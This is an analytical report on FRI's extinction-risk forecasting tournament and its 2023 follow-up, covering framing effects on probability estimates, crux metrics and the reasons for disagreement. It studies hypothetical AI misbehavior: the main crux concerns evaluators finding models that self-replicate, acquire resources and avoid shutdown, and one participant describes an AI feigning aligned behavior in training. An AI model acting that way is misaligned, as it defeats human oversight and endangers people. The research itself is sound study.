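Fatigue could explain why the groups still disagreed at the end, although few of even the most active participants changed their minds. It cannot explain the initial disagreement, because participants made their first forecasts before the debate could tire them. Forecasts from each stage would offer another check. If fatigue was the cause, participants should have changed their forecasts often at first and rarely after the organizers merged the teams, and teams that were still active in the later discussions should have changed theirs more than teams that had stopped talking.

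The record of the most active participants is weaker evidence against the complaints about format, because a person can post every day on 20 questions, wait a week for replies, and never have a proper argument about AI with someone who disagrees.

Karger objects that critics can say of any study that participants should have spent more time on it. He believes the XPT got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of these risks. His objection is fair against a critic who never says how much effort would be enough, but it is weaker against the specific complaints, several of which he accepts. He would now ask fewer questions or give each group a single topic, and he would give the debates more structure. Morris writes that FRI planned more structured debates to make sure the failure to converge was not a fluke of the method, and that participants in the first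 one had 50 to 100 hours for AI alone.

In response to the departures, FRI surveyed about 100 experts for its next large study of nuclear risk without asking them to spend months in discussion. Karger reasoned that because people in the XPT had ended up so close to where they began, experts' first answers were worth collecting on their own.

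## How the wording of the questions affected the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in two ways, and the typical answer changed by a factor of more than half a million. People's first answers are useful only if they would stay roughly the same when the question is asked differently. As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the test on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knows how much the tournament's own figures depend on wording.

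### The public survey

Alongside the XPT, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI. The graduates answered a subset of the XPT's questions without giving reasons for their forecasts. When FRI asked for percentages, the graduates' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he at first wondered whether FRI had learned anything from the tournament that it could not have learned from random people on the internet.

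FRI then gave the same group a different form. Karger suspected that people who write down a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. So the new form listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each danger.

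| Median answer | Public | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, as a percentage | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, as a percentage | 2% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100, as odds, with examples | 1 in 15 million | not asked | not asked |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, as odds, with examples | 1 in 30 million | not asked | not asked |
| Year of human extinction | 2500 | 15,000 | 6261 |
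| People born from 2023 onwards | 9 billion | 500 billion | 135 billion |

The estimated risk of extinction from all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimated risk from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The last two rows give some idea of which answer was closer to what the public believed. If the risk is the same every year, an even chance of extinction by 2500 implies a chance of about 11% by 2100, which is not far from 5%. A chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 would mean that extinction took about 800 million years to become as likely as not. But a reader of Williams's post suspected that people had imagined an extinction scenario and written down its date without considering how likely it was.

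The public's answer of nine billion future births also suggests that they hadn't thought very hard. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people would be born by about 2092, four centuries before the date they gave for extinction. Williams points out that even if women had 1.2 children each, about half today's figure, at least 10 billion more people would be born before 2200.

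### The odds or the examples

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the change to anchoring, people's tendency to shift an uncertain guess towards a number they have just seen. In a well-known experiment, people gave higher estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations after a roulette wheel had stopped on a high number. The figures for lightning and the presidency in FRI's second survey could have anchored answers in the same way, and titotal thinks the phrase "1 in X" also reminds people of lotteries.

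Anchoring could also have raised the first set of answers. In daily life, people nearly always see percentages between 1 and 100, so someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may write 1% or 2%. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As Karger remembers it, a journalist asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist and then offered about 15%.

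titotal describes a related mistake with an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes. Asked about the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, Ed feels that being 99% sure it won't happen would be arrogant, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed thinks he is being modest, but his answer is about 700 times too high.

FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its comparison can't separate their effects. In an online discussion of the results, one reader thought the examples of rare events had caused most of the difference. He suggested showing some people the same rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others the odds of fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. A critic of the XPT's figures expected the odds format to lower estimates even with minimal examples, because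 people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events.

In a later partial test, FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the rarest one left. This suggests that the examples influenced at least those people. Karger doesn't know whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or were just trying to say that the risk was as low as possible. In the second case, their number depended on where FRI ended its list. Copying the presidential example can't fully explain the answers, though, since both medians were lower than 1 in 10 million.

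Toby Ord's estimates are weak evidence that the question format alone doesn't explain the high answers. He stated several of his estimates as odds, including 1 in 6 for all existential risks together, and they were still high. But unlike the survey respondents, Ord had spent years on the subject.

### Whether tournament participants were affected

The size of the effect surprised FRI's staff. One employee said that FRI had thought about framing when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this kind. The employee wrote that most experts had arrived with considered views, and expected this to make them less sensitive to wording than the public. The employee expected the same of superforecasters because they are more used to working with probabilities.

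The critic agreed, but replied that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still matter. If using odds had lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, both groups would have been less sensitive to wording than the public, as the employee predicted, but their estimates would still have changed enormously. People who quote the experts' median as a reason to take AI seriously might be quoting 1 in 50,000 instead.

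Some XPT participants gave tiny numbers even when asked for percentages. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. A chart by titotal shows AI experts' answers for about the same period ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Being able to give a very small number doesn't mean that participants chose the right one.

The participants' answers about future births were also more consistent with their extinction dates than the public's were. Williams calculates that if the current birth rate continued until the year each group gave for extinction, there would be three to four times as many births as the two groups of participants predicted, and about seven times as many as the public predicted. Falling birth rates could explain part of the mismatch for all three groups.

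The experts' existing views may themselves have been anchored, which makes them less reassuring. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's rough guess can become the "moderate" position in a community as others adjust their estimates towards it. This may have happened with the XPT experts who cited Ord to defend their forecasts.

Wording also affects the answers of AI experts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a median date of 2047 for AI matching humans at all tasks, but 2116 for AI being able to automate all human labor. The questions are not identical, but the difference between them seems too small to explain a 69-year gap.

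### A distortion that everyone shares

The experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same format, so even if asking for percentages made all the XPT's estimates far too high, that would not explain why the two groups disagreed. Suppose the format multiplied everyone's estimate of extinction from AI by 100. Without it, the experts would have said 0.03% and the superforecasters 0.0038%. The experts' estimate would still be 7.9 times the superforecasters', although the gap would shrink from 2.6 percentage points to 0.026.

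Anchoring may work more like a pull towards a particular number. Suppose both groups felt drawn to 5% and reported the geometric mean of that anchor and their real belief:

reported estimate = √(belief × 5%)

Superforecasters who reported 0.38% would then have believed about 0.03%, and experts who reported 3% would have believed 1.8%. The experts' actual estimate would have been about 62 times the superforecasters', so the wording would have hidden most of the disagreement.

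Framing could have created the whole gap only if it inflated the experts' estimates about eight times as much as the superforecasters'. The critic's invented figures happen to meet this condition. Lowering the superforecasters' 0.38% by three orders of magnitude gives about 1 in 263,000, and lowering the experts' 3% by four gives about 1 in 333,000, so the experts would end up slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

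The wording could explain the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters if it did not affect superforecasters and affected experts only a sixth as much as it affected the public. A factor of eight is about 0.9 orders of magnitude, which is less than a sixth of the change in the public's estimate for AI. The critic expected the effect to be weaker for superforecasters than for experts, as this explanation requires.

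One pattern in the forecasts also fits the idea that experts were reluctant to write very small percentages. In Hadshar's medians for extinction from AI, the experts' probability is about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030, so the ratio is largest where the probabilities are smallest. But the same pattern would appear if the experts expected dangerous AI sooner, and their forecasts for AGI suggest that they did.

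Other answers make unequal distortion less likely. The near-agreement on natural causes counts against it to some extent, and the groups also differed on questions that did not ask for a probability. The superforecasters' median date for extinction was about 13,000 years away and the experts' about 4,200. Since nobody had to write a small percentage to answer, the format can't account for that difference. (These are forecasts about all dangers by experts of all kinds, and the uncertainty around them is enormous, so they don't settle the matter for AI.)

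The participants' written arguments are the best evidence against the framing explanation. XPT teams argued about whether AI would want to kill people, whether it could, and whether anyone would let it control weapons. People who shared a view of AI and only expressed it with different numbers would have had little to argue about. Wording may have changed the size of the gap, but it probably did not cause those disputes.

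### Research on very small probabilities

After the tournament, FRI made small probabilities a separate research topic. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) writes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but tend to greatly overestimate its probability when asked about it. A survey about extinction can therefore raise the estimates it is meant to measure.

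FRI planned to pay skilled forecasters to judge tiny probabilities and to check whether their answers contradicted each other. It also planned to test them in simulated worlds where researchers could know the true probability. Another idea was to ask only whether a danger was more or less likely than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

The answers could affect policy. Some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, thought people would mostly err upward, writing 0.001% when they meant 0.000001%. He suggested asking forecasters to choose an order of magnitude first and then narrow it down. He also wanted them to see what their answers implied. For example, someone who gives 1% to extinction from all biological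 causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics is implying that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk.

By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov, a co-author of the 2022 proposal, was leading a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers can word a question about the chance of dying from lightning or a falling fridge in several ways, then compare the answers with the real rates. Some wordings had produced more accurate answers than others, but the experiment had reached only a few hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up.

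A method that works for fridges may still fail for AI, because nobody has a record of extinctions to check it against. Even a good record can be of little help, as titotal shows with data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending the trend in their death tolls to all of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because it depends on the trend continuing for seven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

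### Thresholds, dates and the long list of questions

To meet the 5,000-survivor threshold for extinction, 99.99994% of humanity would have to die. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Morris's post, guessed that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%. Those would leave between 80 million and 800,000 people alive, so forecasters who pictured them would have overestimated the probability of extinction as FRI defined it. Grilo suggested asking about several levels of loss in between. Neither the threshold nor the argument about remote villages explains much of the gap on AI, because neither applies to the questions about catastrophe.

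The five-year limit on catastrophes excluded slow disasters. FRI did not ask about a catastrophe from climate change partly because climate change would take longer than five years to kill 10% of humanity. A gradual decline under AI would not have counted either, however many people it eventually killed.

The questions ended at 2100, so a forecaster who feared an AI disaster in 2150 could give almost the same answer as one who feared none. FRI's 2023 follow-up found much less disagreement about the risk over the next 1,000 years. The cut-off can therefore make two groups seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous when they mostly disagree about the timing. That is still a real disagreement, and it matters to anyone deciding what to do now.

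The recruit who left the XPT early compared its many questions about extinction to a push poll, a survey that tries to plant an opinion while pretending to ask for one. If he was right, the questions should have made both groups more worried. This may have happened before participants gave their first forecasts, in which case comparing those forecasts with later ones would not show it. But both groups' median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 fell over the following months, so seeing the same questions for longer did not make them more worried about AI.

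## The 2023 follow-up that tested four explanations

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk for an adversarial collaboration, a study in which they tried to find out why they disagreed. FRI paid participants by the hour, and the participants spent much of that time looking for cruxes, preferably questions that would have answers by 2030.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have engaged with or understood each other's arguments. They might have expected different developments by 2030, or different developments in the longer run. Or their worldviews might have differed on much more than AI. A journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

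### Eight weeks on one question

The skeptical group had 11 members, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for their good rationales and cooperative manner. The concerned group also had 11 members, whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. To find them, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

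FRI asked participants to work three to ten hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped in on the project's online forum when a discussion turned combative. The single topic, live conversations and moderators addressed several complaints that participants had made about the 2022 tournament.

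Most of the teaching was aimed at the skeptics. FRI asked them to read *The Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The project was therefore a good test of Scott Alexander's suggestion that superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worry, but a weaker test of the suspicion that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics.

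Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Rosenberg and colleagues report these estimates:

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
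| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The figures of 25% and 0.1% that Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris were the two groups' starting medians. By the end, the gap between the medians had shrunk by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and almost all of the change came from the concerned group. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one more raised an estimate only to correct a typing error, so the skeptics' median rose while their mean fell.

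Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had responded to AI more seriously than they had expected. By the end of May, most of the leading figures in the field had signed a public statement about the danger. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of relevant evidence, on how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The five-point drop is therefore poor evidence that the skeptics persuaded anyone.

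FRI chose these participants because they disagreed so much. The concerned group's final median was 20%, about 170 times the skeptics' 0.12%. In the XPT, the AI experts' final figure for extinction was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Few participants in the follow-up had estimates near 3%, and the reasons for their disagreement may not explain the smaller one in the XPT.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

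In a survey at the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups gave much the same arguments for low risk, including that many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the argument for danger is mostly theoretical. They also gave largely the same arguments for high risk, including that progress has been fast, nobody knows how to align advanced AI, and competition makes developers careless.

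When the skeptics described the concerned group's position, they left out an important argument the group had made, that humanity's survival would itself require many things to go right. A reader pointed out this omission in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. The skeptics did include an argument that the concerned group emphasized much less, that people should be cautious about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely.

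Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them or had its facts wrong, but FRI did not ask everyone whether they felt understood.

Rosenberg and colleagues call these results "moderate evidence" against the idea that the groups disagreed because they had not engaged with each other, which seems about right. Listing an opponent's arguments is easier than seeing why the opponent finds them convincing, and the researchers acknowledge that a deeper understanding may take longer to reach. But the skeptics had read the material, questioned the specialists and worked on AI for a median of 80 hours, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. It should have risen more if they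 had been giving low estimates because they didn't know the arguments.

Many participants in other adversarial collaborations have also kept their original beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change and 24% reported none. Another 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, for example that each theory had "evolved a bit".

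### How to measure a crux

If the two sides understood each other, perhaps they disagreed because they expected different things to happen. FRI's staff and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff picked about 11 of the most promising and turned them into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more, some of which were fuller versions of earlier ones.

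A good crux must be reasonably likely to resolve either way, and its answer must change the forecaster's estimate of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, an online repository of the study's data and code, includes a counterexample from a participant with the alias Eve. Eve put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 3% and the chance of a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030 at 15%. Eve's estimate of the risk would be 3% with or without the attack, so the question was worthless as a crux for Eve.

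The "value of information" (VOI) puts a number on this. Let p be someone's current estimate of the risk, c the chance they give to an event, q₁ their estimate of the risk if the event happens and q₀ their estimate if it does not. FRI asked for the first three and calculated q₀, because a consistent person's current estimate must equal the weighted average of the two later ones:

p = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₀

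The VOI is the average distance between the current estimate and the later one:

VOI = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)

where the distance between two probabilities is

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

with logarithms to base 10. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the estimate stays the same. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. By this formula, the second change still counts about nine times as much as the first, but if they had squared the differences it would have counted 900 times as much.

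The answer to the most informative question possible would reveal whether AI causes a catastrophe. That question's value of information (VOI) is 0.24 for someone who puts the risk at 25%, but only 0.0034 for someone who puts it at 0.1%, because that person is already almost sure of the answer. The researchers therefore also express each VOI as a percentage of the maximum possible for the person concerned.

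Another measure, the "value of discrimination" (VOD), covers two people at once. It is the amount by which an answer would reduce their disagreement, on average. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is

G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

and the VOD is

VOD = G now − [c × G if the event happens + (1 − c) × G if it does not]

Two people usually give the event different chances, so c combines them using the geometric mean of their odds. The two should end up closer together if VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

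The researchers illustrate an almost perfect crux with two invented people. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their disagreement is almost entirely about whether the growth will happen, so finding out once 2030 has passed would remove 99.3% of it.

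### One crux worked through

The best real crux was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, is an organization that tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question would narrow the disagreement more than any other question due to resolve by 2030.

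Rosenberg and colleagues work through the figures for the pair in the middle of the ranking, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the evaluator finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
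| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise between 15% and 31.5% is 22.2%, so the average gap after the answer is

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about one point less than the present 22.7. The researchers give 21.48, a fall of 1.22 points, which is the result of taking 5.35% off the present gap. But the 5.35% is a reduction in the logarithmic measure G, and the plain average of the gaps falls by slightly less. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

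If the evaluator finds the abilities, Yael and Blake both become more worried, Yael by much more, and the gap between them widens by almost eight points. The gap narrows only if the evaluator finds nothing, because Yael is then somewhat reassured and Blake hardly reacts. Learning the answer narrows the gap on average only because both think the evaluator is more likely to find nothing.

Blake is unusual in caring so little about a positive finding. The median skeptic said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which is a tenfold increase. Yet the skeptics expected to learn little from the question, because their median chance that the evaluator would find these abilities was only 1%. Suppose one person held all three of those median views. If the evaluator found nothing, this person's estimate would have to be about 0.091%, since

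1% × 1% + 99% × 0.091% ≈ 0.1%

In 99 cases out of 100, the estimate would fall by less than 0.01 percentage points, and in the remaining case it would rise by 0.9 points. The average size of the change, whether up or down, is about 0.02 points.

This follows from starting with a low estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Someone at 25% can consistently expect much larger changes. Yael's VOI for this question is about 4,000 times Blake's.

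The same figures show what the two groups were really arguing about. The concerned group's median chance that the evaluator would find the abilities was 25%. If the typical skeptic accepted that figure but kept their own view of what the finding would mean, their estimate would rise only to

25% × 1% + 75% × 0.091% ≈ 0.32%

Unlike Alice and Bob, the two groups disagreed mostly about what the event would mean. One skeptic, James, said a positive finding might not be alarming because the abilities could be very weak, the question didn't require the AI to harm anyone, and the discovery would probably lead people to work harder on safety.

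Some concerned participants similarly said they would worry less after a positive finding, because it would mean evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. Others would worry more because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, and some could not decide which effect was stronger. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong found some of the detailed criteria confusing. The reader thought one criterion was much harder than the rest and, for a leading model built for specialized hardware, would be a job for a team of human engineers.

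### What would change each side's mind

The groups overlapped less on the other cruxes than on this one. The table gives median answers to some of the questions, all about events by 2030. For comparison, the groups' median estimates of the risk at the start were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event | Chance, concerned | Risk if it happens, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Risk if it happens, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
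| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
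| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |

For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most from a change among superforecasters, and the concerned group from a change among AI safety researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this pattern is more likely to be a sensible use of information than conformity, because someone whose reasoning you trust has probably seen something important if they have changed their mind by 2030.

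Few of the skeptics shared this trust. Of the nine who answered the question about safety researchers, seven would not change their estimates at all. One of them, Gus, said that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him and had not convinced him so far, so he was not sure why he should follow them if they changed their minds. Learning the answer to the question would therefore probably widen the gap between the groups. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, it would grow from 30 percentage points to about 33. The researchers will probably not halve their estimates, and the concerned member would then become more worried while the skeptic's estimate stayed the same.

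Some common topics in discussions of AI risk hardly mattered to either group. The median participant on each side would learn nothing from finding out whether the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, whether the government required companies to test AI systems before release, or whether AI became a party-political issue. In some cases, the reason may be how the question was worded. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek power and resources, but a question that required four published examples of this had no value to the median participant. Some participants thought such examples would be easy to produce, and one asked who would decide what counted.

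The rankings are also uncertain. Each group had at most 11 people, so the median is one person's answer, and the researchers found that chance could account for many of the differences between questions. Answers also differed between two versions of another question, which asked how high the later risk would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% after ten minutes' thought on one version, and 17% after about an hour on the other, which is below their starting estimate.

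Different expectations about the years to 2030 do not seem to explain most of the disagreement, at least on the questions the Forecasting Research Institute asked. The institute suggests that no single question could explain much more of it, because people who shared such a crux would already disagree less. That isn't logically necessary, since Alice and Bob are 39 points apart and have an almost perfect crux.

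A more serious gap is that FRI asked about the events one at a time. A skeptic who would be unmoved by any one of them might change their mind if AI systems copied themselves, wrote better AI software without permission and swung an election. The cruxes are also likely to be related, so nobody can estimate their joint effect by adding up their separate effects. The 5% applies to one question and isn't a limit on what people could learn by 2030.

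### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on the distant future. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important areas.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. These included extinction caused by AI or by people misusing it, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. Rosenberg and colleagues give these medians:

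| At least one of these outcomes | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group put almost all of the danger in this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium. The groups' totals are less alike than they look, since at least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a lower probability of avoiding all of these outcomes than the skeptics' median of 70%. That median implies a 30% total risk, but the skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to 39.6% because medians need not add up.

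Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it would never happen. Since the skeptics expected powerful AI this century, their date implies a delay of 350 years or more. They gave several reasons for it:

- The last few percent of human tasks might be very hard to automate, as self-driving cars have shown.
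- AI might be slow to master physical work, which it would need in order to control resources.
- It might run out of useful training data.
- People might build powerful AI and choose not to use it widely. The skeptics gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The groups may have disagreed about more than when AI would become dangerous, although one of the skeptics, James, came close to saying that timing was the only difference. He said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later, because it would take time for people to build such an AI, for it to go wrong, and then for it to kill everyone.

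Timing explains only part of the disagreement, and the arrival date of powerful AI explains almost none, because both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen after it arrived. If all the risk comes from powerful AI, the skeptics' final estimate implies a chance of catastrophe of about 0.13% once it exists (0.12 / 0.9), and the concerned group's implies about 23% (20 / 0.88).

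The groups also had different outcomes in mind. The concerned group's median probabilities of extinction before 2100 were 12% from AI causing it intentionally, 3% from AI causing it by accident, and 0.5% from people misusing AI. The skeptics gave 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. These add up to 15.5% out of the concerned group's 35%, but only 0.06% out of the skeptics' 7.6%. In this century at least, the skeptics were mostly thinking of harms that people would survive. They gave a higher probability than the concerned group to misuse of AI making people's lives much worse (4% versus 2%). The 30% and 40% figures combine these harms with extinction, so readers cannot tell from them whether the skeptics expected extinction later or expected something milder.

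Answers to another question support this reading. FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The skeptics thought this about ten times as likely as an existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors clearly affected their forecasts. But the groups were still 31 percentage points apart on an outcome that leaves up to three billion people alive.

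Participants also disagreed about what an advanced AI would want, as the XPT's teams had, and this question had little to do with dates. Some skeptics expected AI to pick up human values from the human data used to train it, and others thought that deception and violence would do an AI more harm than good. Stella, a concerned participant, warned that an AI could learn to imitate human behavior in training without sharing the motives behind it, and then act quite differently in a new situation.

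The forecasts of economic growth are further evidence that the disagreement was not only about timing. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Every forecast in the concerned group was higher than every skeptic's. Yet learning who was right about growth would probably have widened the gap on AI risk. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would mean that people had learned to control AI.

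Several skeptics objected to the idea that they were not worried. One said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies, because both were far too high. The skeptics' median estimate for that outcome was 1%.

### What "worldview" explains

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many of the arguments were more about how the world works than about AI. The skeptics tended to think that the world is too complicated for theories about the future to prove correct, that big changes take a long time, and that people respond to problems as they appear. The concerned participants often started from what happened to other animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and thought the past was a poor guide to something as new as AI. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the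 extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would continue to live safely alongside something much smarter than them.

Teshi, a concerned participant, said that a skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities, while a concerned person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive and does the same. If each list has four items, each with a 50% chance, the skeptic's method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned person's gives 94%. Both have multiplied correctly, and new evidence about one item would not settle which list to use.

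This could explain why the debate changed so few minds. Participants could accept a new fact, fit it into the list they already had, and end up with views close to their original ones. It also fits the XPT's finding that people who worried more about AI tended to worry more about other dangers.

The Forecasting Research Institute writes that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the summary objected to calling this a difference in "worldview" unless the concerned participants reason the same way about other subjects. If they do so only for AI, the reader argued, they might be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

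Another reader attributed the difference to the positions themselves. On this view, a skeptic only has to point out that AI has never wiped out humanity, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. The concerned group therefore needed long arguments. The first reader agreed but didn't think this helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people with good forecasting records. He admitted that he would have seen the result differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to 1% or 2%.

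The project cannot settle whether the worldview explanation is right, because FRI didn't measure anyone's worldview. Rosenberg and colleagues say a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope and offer their remarks as observations. Much of the support for the worldview explanation therefore comes from the weakness of the other explanations, which FRI did not rule out completely. FRI tested short-term expectations one question at a time and found large differences in the groups' long-term expectations.

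The last two explanations are also hard to separate. Someone who believes the world changes slowly will expect AI to take over slowly, so the skeptics' date of 2450 could reflect either a long-term expectation or their worldview. The worldview explanation adds something only if a person's worldview also predicts what they think about other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to find out whether the two groups' different attitudes to theoretical arguments carry over to other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts.

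## The organizers' 2025 explanation and what supports it

In their 2025 journal article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues attribute the deadlock to how people look for evidence. Four months of discussion moved neither side, which they would find puzzling if the participants had been Bayesian agents, who revise their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. They find it less puzzling if participants had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. In their account, people do this more freely when the result is less likely to embarrass them, and a forecast for 2100 carries almost no risk of embarrassment.

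The 2025 explanation differs from the worldview explanation that came out of the 2023 follow-up. Both could be true of the same person, since someone can hold a worldview and also search for evidence that confirms what they already believe. In its 2023 report, FRI said the tournament's most puzzling scientific question was why rational forecasters failed to converge.

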